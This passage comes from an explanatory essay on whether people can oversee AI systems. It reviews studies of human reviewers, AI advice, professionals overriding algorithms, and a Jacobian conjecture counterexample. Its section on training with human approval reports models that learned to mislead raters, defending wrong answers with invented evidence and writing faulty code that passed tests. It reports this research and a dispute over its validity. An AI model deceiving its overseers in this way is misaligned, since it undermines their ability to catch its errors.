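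Their own method, BinProp, first has a model build a stock of general motifs. The model proposes one motif at a time, and a program keeps it only if it is more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and doesn't largely repeat a better motif. For example, being ahead in material occurs in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a move, BinProp picks the motifs from this stock that best fit the move's consequences.

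| Model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |

All eight models improved, but even the best score, 29.6%, was below chance. A rule that answered at random for every position would average about 35%, because it would be right about half the time in each group and a little less often in its worst one. The motifs may still contain some chess knowledge, since sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often when the researchers used them to choose between continuations. But a typical motif seems to fail badly on at least one group, probably the lookalikes, which are the positions where a reviewer would most need help.

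Press and Golubev also showed pairs of explanations to 15 titled chess players, most of them one or two ranks below grandmaster. The same language model wrote both explanations in each pair, one with BinProp and one without, and the player chose which better explained why one position was better than another. The players preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes 50%, or no preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time.

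Even a clear preference wouldn't have shown that the explanations help people find errors. The players already knew which position was supposed to be better, and only had to say which explanation of it they preferred. They could easily have preferred one that made a mistaken verdict sound sensible.

BinProp would also have trouble exposing the engine's mistakes, because it relies on the engine's scores to decide which positions are good or bad. If Stockfish misjudged a position, BinProp would look for motifs that fit the misjudgement. Press and Golubev don't claim that the motifs reproduce the engine's reasoning, so the explanation wouldn't reveal where that reasoning went wrong either. To find out whether such explanations help reviewers, researchers would have to show them a mix of sound moves and real engine errors, classified using a tablebase or a much stronger engine. They would then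 measure how often reviewers catch the errors and how often they wrongly flag sound moves, with and without the explanations.

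## Experiments in which people check the work of language models

Researchers have already run a similar experiment with language models instead of chess engines. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, some of which a model had answered correctly and others incorrectly. Some items were about whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, and others were about whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. The rest tested reasoning, bias, factual and cultural knowledge, or the ability to judge which reply a user would prefer.

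People worked either alone or with one of two kinds of AI help. Three people answered each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer. The researchers compared the answers of people working alone with the model's answers. Because these people never saw the model's answers, the comparison shows whether they could have corrected the model but not whether they would have overruled it.

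### How often people are right when the model is wrong

Shi and colleagues call the share of items that people get right and the model gets wrong the opportunity. The risk is the share that people get wrong and the model gets right. Someone who could always tell which of the two to believe would reach an accuracy of

Best possible accuracy = model's accuracy + opportunity

People working alone were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The person was right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), while the model was right and the person wrong on 15.5% (the risk). Someone who always picked the correct answer when either had given it would therefore have been right on 78.0%.

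A second AI model would have helped less than people did. On the held-out test items, choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answers and people's would have given 79.1% accuracy, while choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answers and those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have given only 74.9%. Gemini was about as accurate as the people, but its errors overlapped more with Sonnet's. Reviewers are useful when they fail on different items from the system, even if they are no more accurate.

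The researchers wanted tasks that left room for improvement, so they dropped any dataset on which a trial model scored 70% or more. The 12.7% therefore doesn't measure how often people could correct a model in ordinary use. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where the model beat people by 19 percentage points, the opportunity was 8.9%. The opportunity can't exceed the model's error rate, so for a system that errs 2% of the time it is at most 2%.

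### Why overall accuracy can hide lost corrections

The first kind of help showed people Sonnet's three most likely answers, each with a short reason. The researchers put the answers in random order and left out Sonnet's confidence, to discourage people from just following its top answer. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

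Both results can hold because people did better on the items that Sonnet got right. The table rescales the results to 1,000 items.

| | Right answers on the 347 items Sonnet got wrong | Right answers on the 653 items Sonnet got right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 127 | 498 | 625 |
| People with three suggested answers | 71 | 546 | 617 |

With help, people gained 48 right answers and lost 56. Sonnet had already answered the 48 correctly, but it was wrong on the 56, where people's right answers could have corrected it. The share of cases in which people could have corrected Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Disagreement between a person and Sonnet also became a slightly less reliable sign that Sonnet was wrong. When exactly one of them was right, it was the person 45% of the time without help and 40% of the time with it.

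The second kind of help had a similar effect. Gemini split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that Gemini got wrong when working alone. The split was meant to use people where Gemini was unsure, but on the cultural questions Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions itself, so people mostly looked over its work.

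Offering people alternatives didn't help them when Sonnet's top answer was wrong. When the right answer was also on the list, people choosing from it picked the right answer only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the items about preferred replies, which is worse than picking at random. People couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so the reasons given for the wrong answers were probably more convincing.

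In one of the preference items, a user asked whether music can have bad effects, and two replies made the same four points. One ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three people working alone chose that reply, as the user had. Sonnet's suggestions described the question about the film as out of place, and all three people who read them chose the other reply. Neither the participants nor Sonnet had the earlier conversation, which might have explained the question. Sonnet's criticism was reasonable without that context, so this "error" may partly reflect missing information.

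Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused these changes. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed. Only 11 people worked alone on the robot tasks, so a few careful individuals could have affected the result. It is also unclear who searched the web. The assistants couldn't search, although the models that set the benchmark could on two of the datasets. This may be one reason the suggestions lowered people's accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26.3 points.

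Still, a difference in general ability can't easily explain the pattern. A weaker group should have done worse on both kinds of item, but the people with help did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if they were following its suggestions. Explanations had a similar effect in the earlier experiments with reviews and test questions.

### Choosing whose answer to use

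An organisation could collect both the model's and people's answers and choose between them item by item. Shi and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, most based on how confident the model and the people were. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the chosen answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than those from the more accurate source alone.

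The rules failed because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. If you take one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the three people. On some unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. In 39 of these cases the people were right, but the rule kept Sonnet's answer because Sonnet was as consistent as they were.

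Adjusting the confidence scores to match real success rates didn't solve the problem. A model that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One rule fitted to Gemini's scores selected Gemini's answer every time, so it missed all 418 items on which people could have corrected the model. Rules that accepted more of the people's corrections also tended to replace more of the model's right answers with wrong ones.

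### Evidence without a verdict

Choosing between people and a model worked better in an earlier study of a single task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to users. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote.

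The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of the people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority verdict on those sentences gave about 30 more correct answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but a range of other cut-offs also improved accuracy.

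A model's confidence can show when to rely on people if the model's accuracy drops sharply on questions it is unsure about and people's accuracy does not. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the model's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong, and combining its answers with people's raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on the sentences where the fact-checker was unsure. When people saw its reasoning and verdict, they did much better where it was right and significantly worse where it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and the quotations it had selected, they were right 79.3% of the time where its verdict was right, up from 71.3% without help. Where its verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference small enough to be chance.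 This was the only kind of help that improved accuracy where the fact-checker was right without reducing it where the fact-checker was wrong. Using the majority answer of people who saw this evidence, and the fact-checker's verdicts on the other sentences, gave an accuracy of 91.3%.

In a later round, the people had more practice, and individuals working alone were right 82.7% of the time over the whole set. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences. Showing them the full analysis with the verdict and its confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

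These people could search the same web as the fact-checker, and they judged the sentences in question better than it did. Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict may be a good way to protect their own judgement, but this experiment can't show that it would help them judge what they otherwise couldn't. There may be very few kinds of decision that people can still judge better than a superhuman system.

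### Where checking breaks down

The fact-checkers judged one sentence at a time, but people who supervise coding agents, which write and edit programs on their own, have to decide what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python supervise such an agent on six short tasks.

The tasks came in two rounds of three. Each round had one task where the agent wrote correct code, one where its code visibly failed the automatic checks, and one where its code had a silent fault, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions included a warning that passing the checks didn't prove the code was right. People could read the requirements and the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

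They fixed the silent fault in only 28 of 71 attempts. The researchers traced each attempt to find where it went wrong. In one task, a program meant to add up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to check its work, would not necessarily have revealed this fault. A test with a cancelled charge would have been relevant but would have missed it. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero.

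People did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 attempts. In 23 they made only general checks, such as rerunning an example. In 40 they tested something the task specifically required, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the fault. Five times they had this evidence on the screen but didn't realise what it meant.

| | Round 1 (36 attempts) | Round 2 (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 33 | 32 |
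| Tested a specific requirement | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the fault, by any route | 10 | 18 |

People checked about as often in the second round as in the first, but they recognised the fault in 19 of the 20 attempts that produced evidence of it, compared with 11 of 15 before. The improvement in recognising and fixing faults was statistically significant after allowing for differences between tasks, but the apparent improvement in choosing tests could have been chance.

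Between rounds, people saw how their first three solutions had performed. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly. The improvement may therefore come partly from people realising that the experimenters had planted faults. The researchers measured success by whether people fixed those faults, so we don't know whether people also became quicker to suspect correct code. Also, two-thirds of the agent's programs were faulty, and people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

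People were usually confident even when they missed the fault. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had caught the fault, averaging 10.8 minutes when they caught it and 5.8 when they missed it.

Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could easily be misleading.

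More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent faults, with beginners fixing 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But nobody had hidden information from them, and the tasks were simple. Much of the difficulty was in thinking of the right test, which would presumably be even harder for someone reviewing a program they couldn't have written.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

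A reviewer who can't tell whether a decision is sound should say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit that they don't know. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, the researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

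In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and participants who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared on the screen without participants asking for it. They declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

The advice also replaced right answers with wrong ones. When nothing was at stake, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

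Financial incentives made people with access to AI somewhat more willing to decline questions. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the fourth of the five experiments, the researchers reminded people of these payments before every question. Those with AI asked for its advice less often, and the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people without AI. On average, people with AI lost about 6 cents a question, and those without it lost about half a cent.

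Someone with no way to check an AI's answer may reasonably prefer it to a guess, because AI models are often right about simple facts. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI here can't have been sensible delegation, because its answers were nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. The result is still worrying for oversight, because people reported high confidence in answers they couldn't verify. They lacked information rather than skill, since anyone who had just watched the film could have answered. The researchers also note that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

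### Training models on human approval

The way developers train a model can affect how easily people spot its errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The first model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound convincing, this training may make the model more convincing without making it more accurate.

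In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and articles and to write programs. They then asked people to judge the models' output from before and after this training, without telling them which was which. They recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each question, and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

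The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed how often people approved their wrong answers:

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a stand-in for human testing | 29.6% | 47.9% |

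After training, the models defended wrong answers more consistently and backed them with invented evidence that people found more believable. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless.

These models were far from superhuman. The people could see the whole passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long (a token is roughly the size of a short word), but had only three minutes to use it, so they mainly lacked time.

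Later work casts doubt on the explanation. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could only reward an answer for sounding right. In the programming task, the training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

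Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three versions, the questions with a general reward model. They used a newer model that could read the whole story, and they also gave the story to the reward model. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. They had changed several things at once, but when they kept the new model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text clearly mattered.

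Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long document either.

The critics didn't repeat the tests with people, so the finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands. But it is now doubtful whether ordinary training would produce such models. The original study shows what can happen when a model can't learn the right answer and is rewarded for sounding right. In the study, the cause was missing text, but developers could face the same problem if they asked people to rate work too difficult for them to judge.

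### Critics and debaters

A reviewer might catch more errors with help from a second AI system that looks for flaws, or from two systems that argue for opposite answers, as in the debate proposal described earlier. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested the first idea with CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of computer code. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, people did better with CriticGPT than on their own, but no better than CriticGPT did alone.

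The reviewers could read the code, so they lacked skill or time. This makes the study more relevant to superhuman systems than one that hides information from the reviewer. But if the critic does better than the person and the person adds nothing to it, somebody still has to decide whether to trust the critic. Jain and colleagues also mention a trade-off in that study between finding more faults and avoiding invented ones, like the trade-off between hits and false alarms. People might help by rejecting the invented faults.

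Debate experiments with human judges have mostly used reading comprehension. An early one, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), found no benefit from single-turn debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) both found that debate helped judges when only the debaters could read the whole story. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) used language models as judges, so it provides no direct evidence about people.

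Shi and colleagues conclude from this work that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In the two encouraging studies, the judges lacked information but not necessarily skill, and many could probably have answered the questions by reading the story. An honest debater can settle such a dispute by quoting the right sentence, which the judge will understand at once. A club player reviewing a superhuman chess program can already see the whole board but doesn't understand it. Pointing out what is on the board won't fix that, although showing them a short line of play sometimes might.

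Jain and colleagues tried a simple form of debate with judges who were free to look things up. For each sentence that their fact-checker was unsure about, people saw two full analyses with evidence, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The analyses didn't help people when the fact-checker's own verdict was right, or harm them when it was wrong. People did significantly better with the search results and quotations alone. Showing both sides seemed to stop people from following a wrong verdict, but the researchers suspect that people may have just ignored the two analyses.

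That test had only one round, so neither side could answer the other, and it used sentences on which people were already more accurate than the AI. We can learn little from it about judges who are weaker than the debaters. The physics debates and the two games of deception chess described earlier came closer to testing such judges, because the difficulty lay in the subject and not in a hidden text, but the debaters and advisers were people. The encouraging results for debate come from judges who couldn't see the text. None of these experiments tested human judges who had all the information but less skill than the AI systems debating.

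## Studies of professionals who can override an algorithm

Professionals should make better reviewers than lay raters, because they have trained for the decisions they review and sometimes have information about a case that the system lacks. Many also have the authority to overrule the system and must answer for the result. But most of the systems in the studies below were not superhuman, and they produced risk scores, marks or diagnoses of a kind that professionals deal with every day. Their reviewers therefore had an easier task than someone judging AlphaGo's moves.

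### Child-welfare staff and a faulty risk score

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses official records to score the risk to the children on a scale of 1 to 20. If a child's score for predicted risk of removal from home reaches 18, the tool labels an investigation mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

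The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown, using 11,802 calls in which staff were free to decide. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

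Staff seem to have corrected for many of the wrong scores. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that the tool had labelled mandatory by mistake.

The investigations suggest that staff were right to worry about the understated scores. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were understated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest.

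Staff had heard the call, and they could open the original records, which still contained the correct information. Many had also learned to do the job without the tool. They may not have realised that the tool was faulty. Someone who weighed both the score and the records would have produced the same pattern without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but displaying them might also have discouraged staff from opening the records.

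In a longer version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) point out that the fault did not affect calls at random, so calls with understated scores may have been riskier than others with the same correct score. They also found some evidence that staff relied too much on the tool. Among calls with similar correct scores, staff seemed more likely to investigate those the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, and those investigations less often led to services. There were only 41 such calls, too few for a firm conclusion. This finding is compatible with the earlier result, because staff could have investigated wrongly labelled families less often than rightly labelled ones, but still more often than they would have without the label.

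### Teachers and a mark they could add up themselves

The hotline staff needed other information to see that a score was wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers everything they needed on one page: a pupil's exercise, a list stating which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers the pupil had four correct answers and deserved 8, and for others the pupil had one and deserved 2. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that a colleague or an AI had proposed the mark. The teachers then gave their own mark.

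| Proposed mark | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, too generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 marks, or 22%, when the proposed mark was too harsh. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was so imprecise that an effect of the same size could have gone undetected.

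The proposed mark seems to have affected teachers' marking more than the AI label did. It was three marks away from the fair mark. On average, teachers corrected only about half of the error when the proposed mark was too harsh and less than half when it was too generous, although they could have worked out the fair mark by counting correct answers. Some teachers may have had their own views about what the work deserved, but the effect of the AI label remained when the researchers set the fair mark a point higher or lower.

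Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh marks from the AI because harshness made it seem competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when the mark was harsh. The teachers also rated ability only after giving their marks, so the ratings may partly be justifications of those marks.

No pupil's grade depended on the answers. Every proposed mark was wrong, so the experiment can't show how often teachers would have changed a correct one.

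### Physicians who lost confidence in themselves

The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, described earlier, included both correct and incorrect advice, which the researchers had edited by hand. In the first block, when the AI was still 90% accurate, the physicians and students would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it.

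In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they rejected the AI's answer. Their accuracy of 58% was therefore also their hit rate, the share of errors they caught. It was this low even though the researchers had added a further clue by pairing each sound with a picture of a different recording.

Half of the 48 participants had to give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The researchers expected this to protect the participants' judgement, but in the last block this group caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's diagnosis first. With 24 people in each group, we shouldn't conclude that deciding first does harm, but there was no sign of the expected benefit.

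The participants' ratings suggest why. Among those who gave their own diagnosis first, confidence in that diagnosis fell as the experiment went on, although their initial diagnoses became no less accurate. Their confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. They may have taken disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were wrong, especially since they had heard how accurate it was in validation. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 of the 48 said it had become less reliable.

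Professionals can also give a system too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information the AI lacked did. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist's judgement and an AI's prediction are both based on the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence of disease than two separate signs would be.

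### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

In US bail hearings, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

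By law, the judges could consider only the risk of such misconduct, which makes it unusually clear what counts as a good decision. But judges differ in how much risk they accept, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

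About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. 69% of all the judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release, though this figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Luck alone doesn't explain these differences, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and had similar experience and political affiliations. But former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

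The better judges seem to differ from the weaker ones mainly in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on details that predicted little, such as an address in another state. After a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more of the low-risk defendants they saw next, but misconduct didn't detectably fall. The researchers consider this evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive.

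Having more information may also help explain why the hotline staff seem to have done better than most of these judges. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. The report contained some facts that the algorithm ignored, but much less information than staff could get from a call and a family's full records.

This algorithm is the closest to superhuman of the systems in these studies, because it outperformed most of the professionals, though not the best of them. When the researchers replaced it with a more sophisticated model, the share of judges who did worse than the model rose to 95%. But the original algorithm did not make unfamiliar decisions. It added up points for facts such as age and previous convictions, and although the judges had received training in how the scoring worked, most of them couldn't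 tell when to overrule it.

### What happens to the people nobody released

An override often prevents anyone from finding out whether it was justified. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, the court's records will look the same whether the judge prevented a crime or jailed someone harmless. The records can expose a mistaken override only when the judge releases someone whom the algorithm would have detained.

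This can distort a comparison between people and an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm would release 100 defendants, of whom 20 would offend. A judge detains ten of those 20 and releases the other 90 defendants. The records then show ten offences among 90 people, or 11%. A researcher who used that figure for the algorithm would make it look much safer than it is, because the judge prevented half of the offences. If the judge had instead detained ten harmless people, the records would show 20 offences among 90, or 22%, and the algorithm would look slightly worse than it is. Using the recorded rate as the algorithm's own therefore understates both the benefit of good overrides and the harm of bad ones.

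Angelova and colleagues could deal with this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released nearly all of them. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to a judge who released everyone. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of only about 9% among those they detained, with a wide margin of error. Without random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

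Few field studies can fill the gap so conveniently. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem is worse when the person deciding sees information that nobody recorded. Such information is often what would justify an override. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a meta-analysis that covered 22 observational studies and rated the overall evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

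The child-welfare studies have the same gap. Social workers visited only the families that staff chose to investigate, so researchers can use later decisions about services to help judge whether those investigations were worthwhile, but not to learn how many children staff left at risk when they ignored a high score.

### Cancers that appeared after a clear mammogram

In medicine, the missing outcome sometimes becomes known, because a disease that a doctor overlooks may become obvious later. In breast screening, an interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram but before the woman's next scheduled appointment. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes 46 such cases. An AI model marked the correct site of the cancer in 16 of the earlier scans and a wrong site in 11. Radiologists reviewed the scans and judged that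 eight of the cancers had been missed and that 19 of the scans had been correctly read as clear.

The 16 correct marks show that the model could find some cancers that the original screening missed, but they aren't evidence that radiologists had seen those marks and dismissed them. Because all 46 women had cancer, these cases can't be used to estimate how often the model would raise a false alarm about a healthy woman.

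A radiologist who rechecks a mammogram may not be able to tell whether an AI was right to flag it. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 interval cancers from a Swiss screening programme. In 82 of them, radiologists could find no sign of cancer on the earlier mammogram even in retrospect. If an AI had flagged one of those mammograms, a radiologist checking the image would have found nothing to support the flag, although the woman later turned out to have cancer. The flag would have been a sound but unfamiliar decision, unless the tumour had not yet formed and the AI was right only by chance.

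Researchers have followed up flags raised by human readers. In one screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, then discussed those that either had flagged as suspicious and dismissed some of the flags. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that women with a dismissed flag had higher odds of a later cancer diagnosis than women whom both radiologists had cleared from the start. The dismissed flags therefore contained some information. The same kind of follow-up, with an AI as one of the readers, could show how often radiologists are right to dismiss its flags.

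## Cases from mathematics and science

In mathematics, people can often establish that an AI's answer is right even if they could never have found it and don't understand it. This is harder with a decision to jail a defendant, because nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. In 2026, AI systems solved many long-open mathematical problems. Some of the solutions took minutes to check, while others would take experts days or years.

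### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which are built from additions and multiplications. In three dimensions, such a map takes three numbers and returns three numbers. It is locally invertible if two different inputs that are very close together never give the same output. The conjecture said that a polynomial map that is locally invertible everywhere must be fully invertible, so that no two different inputs give the same output, however far apart they are. Mathematicians test for local invertibility by calculating the Jacobian determinant from the map's rates of change. This determinant must not be zero anywhere, which for a polynomial map over the complex numbers means that it must be a nonzero constant.

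In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the conjecture was false. He did so in a very casual social media post, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. He had used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map that takes the numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and returns these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
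- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map is locally invertible. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can add and multiply fractions can confirm this. For the second input, the last expression is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0. If Alpöge had mistyped 13/2 as 11/2, the result would have been 1, and a reader would have known something was wrong without understanding the map.

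The determinant is more tedious to work out by hand, but a computer can calculate it almost instantly. *Jacobian conjecture solution*, a mathematician's blog post, gives a short program for checking the example. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the example with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

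Finding the map was much harder. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of such a map could have had 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, all of which had to be zero. Three general polynomials of the map's degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao therefore thought that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

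Tao's post, written the day after the announcement, also gives an explanation of the counterexample that mathematicians had worked out since. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same cubic. The counterexample is a disguised version of this multiplication. Tao still called one step a "miracle", which he could verify by calculation but could not fully explain geometrically.

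### A long proof with a short statement

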